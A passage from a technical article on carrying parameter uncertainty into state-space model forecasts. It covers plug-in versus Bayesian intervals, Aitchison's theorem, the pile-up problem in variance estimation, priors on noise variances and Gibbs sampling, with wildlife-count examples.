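| 5 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 15 | 2.25 | 2.07 | 2.51 |

Beyond one step, the plug-in forecasts are narrower than even forecasts that use the true parameters. Estimates of persistence tend to be too low in short series, and low persistence implies that shocks fade quickly. Allowing for parameter uncertainty makes the forecast standard deviation 4 per cent larger than the plug-in value at one step and 21 per cent larger at fifteen steps.

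Part of this increase comes from the way the forecast variance depends on the persistence $\varphi$. At long horizons, the variance approaches $1/(1-\varphi^2)$, which rises more steeply as $\varphi$ approaches 1. If $\varphi$ is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the two long-run variances are 3.6 and 10.3. Their average, $E[V(\theta)]$, is 6.9, compared with 5.3 at the average parameter, $\varphi = 0.9$. This difference arises even if the estimate of $\varphi$ has no bias.

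The forecasts also had heavy tails, even though the shocks were normal with a known variance. Kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for any normal distribution, reached 5.4 at twenty steps because different values of the persistence imply different forecast variances.

### When averaging narrows the interval

In the local level model, by contrast, the forecast variance is concave in the signal-to-noise ratio $q$. It rises steeply when $q$ is close to zero and then more slowly, so averaging over $q$ can lower it.

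Suppose the observation-noise variance is 1 and $q$ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45. The one-step forecast variance is 1.250 for the lower value and 1.933 for the higher, so the average is 1.591. A plug-in forecaster who uses the midpoint, $q = 0.25$, reports 1.640, which is 0.049 larger than the average.

The Bayesian variance also includes the variance between the forecast means, which is $d^2/4$ if the two values of $q$ imply present levels that differ by $d$. The Bayesian variance is therefore larger than the plug-in variance only if $d$ exceeds about 0.44.

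The gap between the two levels depends on the recent counts. The filter adds 20 per cent of each forecast error to the level when $q$ is 0.05 and 48 per cent when it is 0.45. After several unsurprising counts the two levels nearly agree, and the Bayesian interval is narrower than the plug-in interval. If the levels agreed exactly before the latest count, that count would have to miss the forecast by about 1.6 to move them 0.44 apart. A surprising count can therefore change the width of the Bayesian interval, which never happens in this model when the parameters are known.

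If the true $q$ were 0.25 and the two probabilities stayed equal, $d$ would exceed 0.44 in about 40 per cent of years, so the Bayesian variance would be below the plug-in variance in most years. The average Bayesian variance would still be slightly higher, at 1.662, because the spread is large in the years when the levels differ widely.

Informative priors can also narrow the interval. In the example of ten counts of an unchanging herd, suppose the agency has long experience with its counting error, so its prior for the noise variance is centred near 1 and carries as much weight as 30 observations. If the ten new counts have a sample variance of 2, the plug-in interval extends 2.63 on either side of the mean, but the Bayesian interval extends only 2.35. The narrower interval is better if the high sample variance arose by chance. But if a less experienced crew made the new counts and the variance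 really is 2, the Bayesian interval will contain the next count only about 89 per cent of the time.

In the drift example, by contrast, no prior can make the Bayesian variance smaller than the plug-in variance. The shock variance is known, so a prior for the drift can shrink the extra term, $h^2/40$, but cannot make it negative.

Whether averaging widens the interval also depends on the interval's stated probability, because a forecast distribution with heavier tails also has a sharper peak. Suppose the variance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and the plug-in forecaster uses 1. Both forecasts then have a total variance of 1, but the Bayesian 95 per cent interval is 4 per cent wider than the plug-in interval, while the 50 per cent interval is 9 per cent narrower.

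### Aitchison's theorem

A wider interval is not necessarily better. One way to compare averaging over the parameters with using a single estimate is to score the whole forecast distribution that each produces. Kullback–Leibler divergence is one such score. It is the log of the ratio of the true density to the forecast density, averaged over outcomes from the true distribution. It heavily penalizes forecasts that assign very low density to outcomes that occur.

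George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, describe a theorem that John Aitchison proved in 1975. A forecaster observes $X \sim N(\mu, v_x)$ and wants to forecast $Y \sim N(\mu, v_y)$. The mean $\mu$ is unknown, both variances are known, and $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $\mu$. The plug-in forecast is $N(X, v_y)$, and the Bayesian forecast with a uniform prior is $N(X, v_x + v_y)$. Averaged over possible values of $X$, their divergences from the truth are

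$$\text{plug-in: } \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{v_x}{v_y} \qquad\qquad \text{Bayesian: } \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{v_x}{v_y}\right)$$

Since $\log(1+r) < r$ for every positive $r$, the Bayesian forecast has the lower average divergence for every $\mu$. George and colleagues write that plugging in the estimate had been the conventional wisdom until then.

The drift example satisfies these conditions, with $v_x/v_y = h/40$. The Bayesian forecast lowers the divergence by about 1 per cent one year ahead, 11 per cent ten years ahead and 31 per cent forty years ahead.

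State-space models with unknown variances do not satisfy the conditions. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) describes another result by Aitchison that is more general but weaker. If the prior is a proper probability distribution, the Bayesian forecast has the lowest possible average divergence over parameter values drawn from that prior. For particular parameter values, a plug-in forecast may still do better.

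Even in the normal case, the uniform prior is not always the best choice. Komaki proved in 2001 that a prior that pulls the estimated means towards a chosen point gives a lower divergence when the forecaster predicts three or more quantities at once. George and colleagues report that this holds for every possible set of true means. An agency with several herds could therefore achieve a lower total divergence than it would with separate forecasts using uniform priors.

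The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over the forecast distribution instead of the true one, so it penalizes narrow forecasts much less. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) shows that under this rule the Bayesian solution is itself a plug-in forecast. The paper also shows that increasing the variance of a plug-in forecast can lower the ordinary divergence. In Aitchison's normal example, the Bayesian forecast keeps the plug-in forecast's centre and increases its variance.

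### Coverage of Bayesian intervals

If the parameters were drawn from the forecaster's prior and the data were then generated from the model, 95 per cent Bayesian intervals would contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time. Frequentist coverage is how often the interval contains the outcome across repeated data sets, with the parameters fixed at their true values. For particular parameter values, this coverage can be above or below 95 per cent.

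In the drift example, a normal prior for the drift with mean zero and variance 1/40 carries as much weight as the 40 changes, so the posterior mean is half the average change. If the true drift is zero, the 95 per cent interval for ten years ahead has coverage of 95.6 per cent. If the true drift is 0.5, which is very unlikely under the prior, the forecast is too low by 2.5 on average and coverage falls to about 89 per cent.

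The exact coverage in the example with ten counts depended on using one particular prior and on the observations being independent. The theorem of Tian and colleagues does not extend to state-space models in general. In those models, observations depend on one another, and no standard prior is known to give exact coverage.

Even a uniform prior builds assumptions into such models. Cooley and Parke point out that a uniform prior over all values of the persistence gives far too much weight to explosive behaviour, because only values between −1 and 1 imply a stationary series. Forecasts two and three steps ahead depend on the square and the cube of the persistence, and no prior can be uniform for both the persistence and its powers, so a prior that is uninformative about next year's forecast is informative about more distant ones.

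### Long records and distant forecasts

The main argument for plug-in forecasts is that the effect of parameter uncertainty fades in long series. Tian and colleagues sketch why. Let $\kappa(\hat\theta)$ be the probability that the future value falls below the plug-in forecaster's upper bound when the estimate is $\hat\theta$. If the estimate were exactly right, this would equal the stated probability, $1-\alpha$. Averaging a second-order approximation over possible estimates gives

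$$E[\kappa(\hat\theta)] \approx (1 - \alpha) + \kappa'(\theta)\,\text{bias}(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa''(\theta)\,\text{Var}(\hat\theta)$$

The typical error in an estimate shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. But overestimates and underestimates largely cancel in the average, and the remaining effect depends on the bias and the variance, which are both of order $1/n$. In the example with an unknown mean and variance, the coverage of the 95 per cent plug-in interval is 89.0 per cent with 10 observations, 93.7 per cent with 40 and 94.5 per cent with 100.

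Averaging over parameter values does not always make the coverage error shrink faster than it does with the plug-in method. Tian and colleagues show that one non-Bayesian version, which averages over estimates from resampled data, has a coverage error of the same order.

The argument from long series assumes a fixed forecast horizon. In the drift example, the excess variance is $h/T$, where $T$ is the number of yearly changes, so it does not shrink if $h$ grows in proportion to $T$. Keeping it below 5 per cent for a forty-year forecast would take more than 800 years of data.

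A large data set can also contain little information about a particular parameter. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) gives an example from outside time series, estimating underlying means for many small areas. The coverage of 95 per cent plug-in intervals ranged from 50.2 to 88.6 per cent across the outcomes studied. Bayesian intervals were typically only 10 to 20 per cent wider, and their coverage ranged from 94.5 to 98.4 per cent. The authors attribute part of the plug-in intervals' low coverage to places where few comparable areas were available to estimate the model.

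In state-space models, the effect of parameter uncertainty on forecast variance can shrink unevenly as the sample grows. Rodriguez and Ruiz ran the Kalman filter with estimated parameters on simulated local level series with $q = 0.25$. The filter understated the error variance of the predicted level by 8.0 per cent with 40 observations, 6.8 per cent with 100 and 1.0 per cent with 500. If the shortfall had been exactly proportional to $1/T$, it would have fallen to 3.2 per cent at 100 observations. The $1/T$ approximation relies on regularity conditions, including that the true parameters lie well inside their permitted range. This condition often holds poorly for short series, because a process-noise variance can be close to zero and its estimate can be exactly zero.

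## When the data cannot tell observation noise from movement in the state

If the agency's count rises by two hundred animals, we can't tell from that count alone whether the herd grew or the observers overcounted. Later counts give some evidence, because an overcount, unlike growth, doesn't carry over into them. In short or noisy series this evidence is weak, and the estimated process-noise variance can be exactly zero even though the herd is changing.

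### One total, many splits

In the local level model, the variance of the yearly changes is $\sigma_\eta^2 + 2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which combines movement in the state with observation noise. Separating the two requires the covariance between neighbouring changes, $-\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, or equivalently their correlation, $-1/(q+2)$. For a record of 41 counts, three ways of splitting a total variance of 2.25 give the following correlations and 95 per cent forecast intervals.

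| Observation-noise variance | Process-noise variance | Correlation of neighbouring changes | 1 year ahead | 10 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 0 | −0.50 | ±2.10 | ±2.10 | ±2.10 |
| 1.000 | 0.25 | −0.44 | ±2.51 | ±3.87 | ±6.61 |
| 0.875 | 0.50 | −0.39 | ±2.65 | ±4.93 | ±9.05 |

With 40 yearly changes, an estimated correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than the difference between the first row and the last. The one-year intervals differ in width by about a quarter, but the widest forty-year interval is more than four times as wide as the narrowest.

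Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently than a single correlation does, but it is still imprecise. Shephard (1993), in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1) and a Local Level*, derives the large-sample variance of the estimated signal-to-noise ratio when the true $q$ is positive. With $T$ changes it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat q) \approx \frac{2}{T}\,\frac{[q(q+4)]^{3/2}}{q + 2 - \sqrt{q(q+4)}}$$

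For $q = 0.25$ and 40 changes, the standard error is 0.21, almost as large as $q$. The agency would need about 110 years of changes before $q$ was 1.96 standard errors above zero. If $q$ were 0.01, it would need about 340 years.

### The pile-up problem

The standard error suggests a bell-shaped spread of estimates around the truth, but $q$ is a variance and cannot be negative. *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a set of notes from the econometrics software maker Estima, points out that in some series the likelihood would be highest at a negative value of $q$ if the model allowed one. The maximum likelihood estimate is then exactly zero. Econometricians call this the pile-up problem, because estimates that would have been negative pile up at zero.

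The level never moves when $q = 0$, but it eventually wanders without limit at any positive $q$. Stock (1994), in *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, links this change in long-run behaviour to the failure of the usual large-sample approximations at $q = 0$.

How often the estimate is zero depends on how the forecaster handles the unknown starting level. The forecaster can treat it as a fixed constant and choose the value that maximizes the likelihood, which gives the profile likelihood. Alternatively, the forecaster can treat it as random, with a very large variance, and average over it, which gives the marginal or diffuse likelihood. In the local level model, the second method uses the likelihood of the yearly changes. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the probability of estimating a deterministic component in the local level*, found that the estimator's properties depend strongly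 on this choice. When the true $q$ is zero, the profile likelihood gives an estimate of exactly zero 96 per cent of the time, and the marginal likelihood does so 66 per cent of the time.

Francke, Koopman and de Vos (2008) explain the difference in *Likelihood Functions for State Space Models with Diffuse Initial Conditions*. The marginal log-likelihood subtracts half the logarithm of the precision with which the data determine the starting level. If the level never moves ($q = 0$), all 41 counts measure it and the precision is 41, in units of the reciprocal of the observation-noise variance. If $q = 0.25$, only the early counts are informative about the starting level and the precision is about 2.6. For the same observation-noise variance, the likelihood ratio of $q = 0.25$ to $q = 0$ is therefore larger under the marginal likelihood than under the profile likelihood by a factor of $\sqrt{41/2.6}$,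 or about 4. Shephard's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Regression Models with Stochastic Trend Components* (1993) reports similar sensitivity in regressions with a moving trend.

One might expect the marginal likelihood to give zero half the time when the true $q$ is zero. The actual figure is higher because of skewness. In long series, the slope of the log-likelihood near $q = 0$ has the same sign as

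$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{u_t^2}{\pi^2 t^2} - \frac{1}{6}$$

where the $u_t$ are independent standard normal variables. This expression averages zero but has a long right tail, so it is negative 65.7 per cent of the time.

For positive $q$, Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, estimated the probabilities from 5,000 simulated series of 500 observations. Their results depend on $\lambda = T\sqrt{q}$, which combines the length of the series with the signal-to-noise ratio. The table converts $\lambda$ into approximate values of $q$ for two shorter records, and the approximation works best when $q$ is small.

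| $\lambda$ | $q$ with 40 observations | $q$ with 100 observations | Zero estimates, profile | Zero estimates, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 88% | 57% |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.0016 | 72% | 40% |
| 7 | 0.031 | 0.0049 | 48% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 30% | 13% |
| 14 | 0.123 | 0.020 | 15% | 6% |

In an older experiment, reported by Shephard, Ansley and Newbold simulated 10,000 moving-average series of 50 observations with a coefficient of −0.9, which corresponds to yearly changes from a local level model with $q = 0.011$. In 3,278 of them, the estimated coefficient was between −0.99 and −1, where the implied $q$ is practically zero. Interpolating in Stock and Watson's results gives almost the same proportion, 33 per cent.

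The estimate of $q$ for precipitation at Lake Superior was about 0.013. If that were the true value, a forecaster with a century of data would still estimate zero about a quarter of the time with the profile likelihood and a tenth of the time with the marginal likelihood. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a level is constant.

### Forecasts from an estimate of zero

When $\hat q = 0$, the plug-in forecast treats the herd's size as constant. The best estimate of that size is the plain average of all the counts, so with 40 counts each has a weight of 2.5 per cent. If the true $q$ is 0.0625, the filter with the correct parameters would give the newest count a weight of 22 per cent. The plug-in forecast therefore responds slowly if the herd has recently shrunk.

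The forecast variance is $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2(1 + 1/n)$ at every horizon, where $n$ is the number of counts, but the true variance grows by $\sigma_\eta^2$ with each year ahead. If the agency knew the herd's present size and the observation-noise variance exactly, and its only mistake was to set $q$ to zero instead of 0.0625, its 95 per cent intervals would contain the count 94.3 per cent of the time one year ahead, 87.6 per cent ten years ahead and 70.5 per cent forty years ahead. Checking only next year's forecasts would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

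The estimated observation-noise variance includes some of the herd's past movement, which widens the short-range intervals. The long-range intervals remain too narrow because observation noise does not accumulate. The problem is worse for forecasts of the herd itself than for forecasts of the counts. With $\hat q = 0$, the interval for the herd allows only for error in the average, so the model implies that the population has no chance of declining.

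Estimation can also make the opposite error and assign all the variation to process noise. Shephard finds a considerable probability that the estimate of $q$ is infinite in very short series. The forecast is then the latest count. If the yearly changes have a variance of 2.25, the ten-year interval is ±9.30, compared with ±3.87 when $q$ is 0.25 and the observation-noise variance is 1.

### Stock and Watson's remedy

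Stock and Watson estimate $\lambda$ indirectly, from a test of whether the level is constant. One such test splits the series at each date within a central range, compares the averages before and after, and keeps the largest F statistic. More movement in the level tends to produce a larger statistic. Stock and Watson simulated the median of the statistic for each value of $\lambda$ from 0 to 30. The forecaster computes the statistic from the data and finds the $\lambda$ whose simulated median matches it. For example, a statistic of 5.0 gives $\lambda = 4.2$, which means $q = 0.0018$ in a series of 100 observations.

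An estimate obtained this way is too high about as often as it is too low. By contrast, when the true $\lambda$ is 5, the maximum likelihood estimate is too low 77 per cent of the time with the profile likelihood and 64 per cent with the marginal likelihood.

The method reduces pile-up but does not remove it, because the estimate is still zero whenever the statistic is below the median it would have if the level were constant. This happens half the time when $\lambda$ is 0 and 29 per cent of the time when it is 4. The method also produces more very high estimates than maximum likelihood. It is roughly as efficient as the marginal likelihood for $\lambda$ up to about 4, but at $\lambda = 10$ an estimate from the marginal likelihood comes within 50 per cent of the true value as often with about three-quarters as many observations.

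Stock and Watson applied the method to quarterly growth in US output per person from 1947 to 1995, using a model in which the average growth rate follows a random walk. Maximising the profile likelihood gave an estimate of no movement in the average, and so a constant trend of 1.80 per cent a year. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points for the average's quarterly movements, and six versions of the new estimator gave values from 0 to 0.13. If the standard deviation is 0.13, trend growth falls from 2.25 per cent in the 1950s to 1.36 per cent in 1990–1995. Projecting 1.36 instead of 1.80 per cent for twenty years changes the forecast level of output per person by about 9 per cent. The data barely distinguish between these estimates, since the 90 per cent confidence interval around the 0.13 estimate runs from 0 to 0.62.

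The lookup table also contains simulation error. In *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)*, a post on Estima's user forum, TomDoan calls the error from using 5,000 simulations considerable and offers a table based on more. According to Estima, the new values for the F-statistic method differ quite a bit from the old ones near the value found for US growth. The method also depends on applying the test to the right model. In *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate of interest*, Buncic (2021) argues that Laubach and Williams apply the method unsoundly because the equation that supplies the test statistic is misspecified. Buncic concludes that the procedure cannot recover the ratio it is meant to estimate.

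### A stationary state with unknown persistence

Adding a persistence parameter makes it harder to separate observation noise from movement in the state. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016) simulated a state that keeps 70 per cent of its value each period, with a measurement-error standard deviation of 0.1. They used seven process-noise standard deviations between 0.01 and 1, so $q$ ranged from 0.01 to 100. For each, they generated 200 series of 100 observations and estimated the persistence and both standard deviations by maximum likelihood. They gave the software the true starting state, which should have made estimation easier.

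The parameter estimates were often far from the truth, and many estimates of the measurement error and the persistence were close to zero. In 29.6 per cent of the simulations, the error in the estimated states was at least 50 per cent larger than when the model used the true parameters. The results were worst when measurement error was large relative to process noise, which is when researchers most need a state-space model.

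The hardest series contain very little evidence about the state's persistence. When the process noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the state has a variance of only 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for the measurement error. The correlation between neighbouring observations is then 0.013, but an estimate from 100 observations has a standard error of about 0.1, so the series is almost indistinguishable from pure noise.

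If the estimated measurement error is zero, the estimated states equal the observations. In some simulations, the error in the states was close to ten times the process-noise standard deviation, as expected if the model treated measurement error as movement in the state. Attributing all the noise to movement can still give the right total variance, so forecasts of the observations may be barely affected even though forecasts of the state are much worse. In the hardest case, a model with zero measurement error and zero persistence would make the long-range interval for the state about seven times too wide.

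When Auger-Méthé and colleagues then fixed the measurement error at its true value and estimated only the other parameters, the share of simulations with the larger state errors fell from 29.6 to 5.0 per cent. Some estimates were still on the boundary, and some confidence intervals still covered every permitted value. Using series of 500 observations also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The problem was less apparent when the persistence was close to 1 or in the local level model, which fixes the persistence at 1.

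The team had first noticed the problem in a study of 15 polar bears. The bears walk on drifting ice, so the model subtracted satellite estimates of the drift from each bear's recorded movement and allowed for error in those estimates. Three bears had estimated drift errors close to zero and relatively high estimates of voluntary movement, which the team used to measure energy use. The researchers had no reason to think these bears were on different ice from the others, so they treated the result as a statistical failure. They suggested, among other things, estimating a single drift error from all the bears together.

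### Priors on the variances

A Bayesian forecast can average over values of $q$ instead of fixing it at $\hat q = 0$. With a continuous prior, the posterior puts all its probability on positive values, so the interval widens with the horizon even when the likelihood is highest at zero. But when the likelihood is nearly flat, the prior determines much of the widening.

Suppose the observation-noise variance is known to be 1 and the likelihood is proportional to $e^{-q/0.1}$, so it is highest at $q = 0$. Future shocks then contribute $h$ times the posterior mean of $q$ to the forecast variance. The table gives this contribution for several common priors.

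| Prior | Posterior mean of $q$ | Contribution at 10 years | Contribution at 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plug-in, $\hat q = 0$) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform on the process-noise variance | 0.10 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Uniform on its standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Half-normal on the standard deviation, scale 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Inverse-gamma on the variance, both constants 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
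| Inverse-gamma on the variance, both constants 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The uniform prior on the variance implies twice as much future movement as the uniform prior on the standard deviation, though both sound neutral. The prior on the variance gives more weight to large values, because equal steps in the standard deviation cover wider ranges of the variance as the standard deviation rises. The inverse-gamma prior became popular because it makes computation convenient, and analysts often choose tiny constants to make it vague. Here, reducing those constants from 0.01 to 0.001 nearly halves the contribution of future shocks. A uniform prior on the logarithm of the variance would not work, because the posterior would have infinite mass near zero.

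One advantage of the half-normal prior is that the agency can relate its scale to the herd. A scale of 0.5 implies that the standard deviation of the yearly change is probably less than that of the counting error. People who know the species can debate that assumption, whereas few could say whether 0.01 or 0.001 is the better inverse-gamma constant.

Vague priors can also make it hard to notice that the data contain too little information. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fitted their simulated series with Bayesian software, no estimate fell on the boundary and most posteriors had a single peak, yet the estimates were often biased. They suggest plotting the posterior draws of the two noise parameters against each other. A strong correlation indicates that the data determine a combination of the two much better than either one alone.

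If a constant level is a serious possibility, the forecaster can give it a positive prior probability. *Specification Tests for Time-Varying Parameter Models with Stochastic Volatility* (Chan, 2015) offers a simple way to compare the constant and moving versions of a model. It writes each state shock as a standard normal variable multiplied by a coefficient that may be positive, negative or zero. The posterior density of this coefficient at zero, divided by its prior density there, measures the evidence for a constant level. A very wide prior on this coefficient has a low density at zero, so it tends to favour the constant version.

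### Measuring or fixing a variance

The most practical remedy is often to get better information about the observation noise, which the agency could do by running two surveys in the same week. Auger-Méthé and colleagues describe work by Dennis and colleagues, who found that such replicate counts can make the two variances much easier to separate, and that adding them may be better than extending the series.

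Knowing the observation-noise variance exactly helps less when the state moves very little. In the local level model with 40 changes, it reduces the standard error of $\hat q$ from 0.21 to 0.16 when $q = 0.25$, but by only about 5 per cent when $q = 0.01$, because the main difficulty then is detecting such small movements through the noise. Replicates also make these movements easier to detect, since averaging two independent counts halves the observation-noise variance and doubles $q$. An agency that uses a published figure for its sampling error should check that the figure covers every source of error. If it leaves out differences between crews, for example, the model will tend to treat them as changes in the herd.

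Some researchers fix the process noise instead. Porteus, Reynolds and McAllister (2019), in *Population dynamics of foxes during restricted-area culling in Britain*, estimated fox densities on 22 shooting estates from gamekeepers' records of foxes seen and killed. Their model updates the population every two weeks, and a process-noise term multiplies the predicted density by a random factor. With a vague prior, the data only weakly identified the standard deviation of this term, so they used fox ecology and values from other studies to fix it at 0.2, or roughly a 20 per cent unexplained change per fortnight.

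They then tried alternatives on two estates, called DLQ and VAR. The table shows the change in average estimated fox density relative to the model with 0.2.

| Process-noise standard deviation | DLQ | VAR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.05 | +14% | +106% |
| Fixed at 0.1 | +41% | +51% |
| Lognormal prior centred on 0.05 | +47% | little change |
| Uniform prior from 0.001 to 1 | −18% | up to −32% |

These changes affect the estimate of the present state, from which any forecast of the fox population would start. Some of them probably reflect computational failure, since small standard deviations caused convergence problems. On DLQ, fixing the standard deviation at 0.05 raised the estimated density by 14 per cent, but a prior that led to almost the same value raised it by 47 per cent. The uniform prior gave estimated standard deviations of 0.30 for DLQ and 0.52 for VAR. On VAR it also implied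 an initial population almost four times what the land could support, which the researchers considered highly unlikely on an estate with a history of culling.

Porteus and colleagues concluded that these problems supported their choice of 0.2. The case for restricting the parameter somehow is stronger than the case for that exact value, because the shocks the model inferred had an average standard deviation of 0.12 across the estates. Fixing the parameter also leaves uncertainty about its value out of every interval. For the natural death rate, which their data also barely identify, the researchers used an informative prior instead of a fixed value so that the results would include this uncertainty. A prior centred near 0.2 would have done the same for the process noise, provided the computation converged.

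## Methods that carry parameter uncertainty into the forecast

Bayesian methods differ mainly in how they draw the parameters. Once they have the draws, they all simulate the forecast in the same way. For the herd, one round of the simulation has four steps:

1. Draw the parameters $\theta$ from their posterior distribution.
2. Draw the herd's present size from its distribution given the counts and that $\theta$.
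3. Draw a random change for each year up to the forecast date and add these changes to the present size.
4. Add a random counting error.

Thousands of rounds give thousands of possible future counts, and the middle 95 per cent of them form the predictive interval. A plug-in forecast replaces step 1 with the fixed estimate $\hat\theta$ in every round and keeps the other three steps.

Each round must use the same $\theta$ throughout. In the earlier drift example, uncertainty about the drift added $h^2/40$ to the forecast variance, or 2.5 at ten years. A program that drew a new drift for every simulated year would add only $h/40$, or 0.25, because high draws in some years would offset low draws in others. Step 2 must also use the same $\theta$, because the estimate of present size depends on it. A larger process-noise variance, for example, puts more weight on the latest count.

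With 1,000 independent rounds, simulation error moves each end of the interval by about 0.08 forecast standard deviations. In linear models with normal noise, the forecaster can remove most of this error by simulating only step 1 and using the Kalman filter to compute the exact forecast mean and variance for each $\theta$. Simulated paths are still useful for questions about several years at once, such as whether the herd will fall below some threshold during the next decade. Helske warns in *Prediction and interpolation of time series by state space models* that simulating each future year separately loses the dependence between years.

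### Exact forecasts when only the scale is unknown

Suppose the agency knows the signal-to-noise ratio $q$ but not the observation-noise variance $\sigma^2$, so the process-noise variance is $q\sigma^2$. The weights in the Kalman filter depend only on $q$, so the agency can run the filter as if $\sigma^2$ were 1 and still get the right point forecasts. Let $e_t$ be the forecast error in year $t$ and $F_t$ the variance that the filter assigns to it. The true variance of the error is $\sigma^2 F_t$, so each $e_t^2/F_t$ is an estimate of $\sigma^2$, and their average is

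$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{e_t^2}{F_t}$$

The number of errors, $n$, is one less than the number of counts, because the first count only sets the starting level. With a prior that is uniform on the logarithm of $\sigma^2$, the forecast for $h$ years ahead is exactly a Student's t distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. Its centre is the filter's estimate of the present level. Once the filter has reached its steady state, its squared scale is

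$$s^2\,(P - q + hq + 1)$$

This is the known-parameter variance from before, with $s^2$ in place of the true observation-noise variance. An inverse-gamma prior also gives a Student's t forecast and has the same effect as adding some extra squared errors. This prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior for $\sigma^2$ is also inverse-gamma. Each new count requires updating only $n$ and $s^2$ along with the usual filter.

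With 11 counts, the 95 per cent interval is 14 per cent wider than a normal interval with the same scale, and with 41 counts it is 3 per cent wider. These percentages are the same at every horizon because $\sigma^2$ multiplies all three parts of the forecast variance.

The result holds only if $q$ is fixed in advance and any prior variance for the starting level is a fixed multiple of $\sigma^2$. If $q$ is unknown, the errors $e_t$ and their variances $F_t$ depend on it in a complicated way, so the posterior has no simple form.

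Many forecasters fix a discount factor $\delta$ instead of $q$. Before each new count, they divide the state-estimation variance by $\delta$, so $\delta = 0.9$ adds 11 per cent to it. In the steady state of the local level model this is equivalent to choosing

$$q = \frac{(1-\delta)^2}{\delta}$$

and $\delta = 0.61$ corresponds to $q = 0.25$. The interval therefore still ignores uncertainty about how fast the state moves. Discounting also needs care beyond one step. Dividing by 0.61 ten times would give the herd's size a variance of about 55 in ten years, compared with 2.89 in the local level model. Forecasters usually avoid this by calculating the implied process-noise variance once and using it for every future year.

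The local level model has only one ratio to fix, so a forecaster can try many values of it. Each value of $q$ gets a posterior weight proportional to

$$p(q)\,\prod_t F_t^{-1/2}\,\left(n s^2\right)^{-n/2}$$

where $p(q)$ is the prior and the rest is the likelihood averaged over $\sigma^2$. The forecast is then a weighted mixture of Student's t distributions. Two hundred values of $q$ require 200 runs of the Kalman filter, which take a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, and the result includes uncertainty about both variances. The approach does not extend far, since a model with four unknown ratios would need 1.6 billion runs at the same resolution.

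### Gibbs sampling

Larger models usually require Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). These methods draw a long sequence of parameter values, each depending on the one before, whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Gibbs sampling does this by alternating between the hidden states and the parameters. In the local level model, it works as follows:

1. Choose starting values for the two variances.
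2. Run the Kalman filter forward through the counts and store the estimated level $m_t$ and its variance $C_t$ for every year.
3. Draw the level in the final year from $N(m_T, C_T)$. Then work backward, drawing each earlier level given the one just drawn for the following year.
4. Treat the drawn levels as if they were observed. Draw a new process-noise variance based on their yearly changes, and a new observation-noise variance based on the gaps between the counts and the levels.
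5. Return to step 2 with the new variances.

Each backward draw in step 3 comes from a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } m_t + \frac{C_t}{C_t + \sigma_\eta^2}\,(\mu_{t+1} - m_t), \qquad \text{variance } \frac{C_t\,\sigma_\eta^2}{C_t + \sigma_\eta^2}$$

For $q = 0.25$ in the steady state, the mean lies 61 per cent of the way from the filter's estimate to the level drawn for the following year. Inverse-gamma priors make step 4 easy, because the new variances are then also drawn from inverse-gamma distributions. The forecaster discards the early rounds, which still depend on the starting values, and simulates the future from the variances and final level of each remaining round.

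Steps 2 and 3, known as forward filtering and backward sampling, draw the whole path of states at once. A simpler sampler would update one year at a time, but each year's state has to stay close to its neighbours, so the path would change slowly. Fearnhead and Sherlock (2025), in *MCMC for State Space Models*, tested such a sampler on a stochastic volatility model, in which the hidden state is the logarithm of the variance of an asset's returns. The sampler accepted over 99 per cent of its proposed changes but explored the possible paths slowly when the state's persistence was close to 1.

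Drawing the whole path does not solve every problem, because the path and the parameters also depend on each other. With 40 yearly changes, the drawn path almost determines the next process-noise variance, to within about 22 per cent, although the counts alone allow a much wider range. Fearnhead and Sherlock relate the sampler's speed to the fraction of missing information:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{E\left[\text{Var}(\theta \mid \text{path, data})\right]}{\text{Var}(\theta \mid \text{data})}$$

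For a single parameter, $\gamma$ equals the correlation between successive draws. When $q = 0.25$ and the observation-noise variance is known, the standard error of 0.16 from the previous section implies a correlation of roughly 0.85. A thousand draws then contain about as much information as 80 independent ones. The sampler is slowest when the process-noise variance may be close to zero, because a tiny variance produces an almost flat path, which produces another tiny variance.

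Writing the model differently can reduce the correlation between successive draws. Fearnhead and Sherlock simulated 200 observations from the volatility model and estimated the overall scale of the returns in two ways. With the scale in the observation equation, the correlation rose from 0.11 when persistence was 0.8 to 0.98 when it was 0.99. With the scale in the state equation, as the state's long-run average, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.29 over the same range. They derive an approximate rule that here puts the switch from the first version to the second at a persistence of 0.986. In the simulations, the second version became better somewhere between 0.95 and 0.975.

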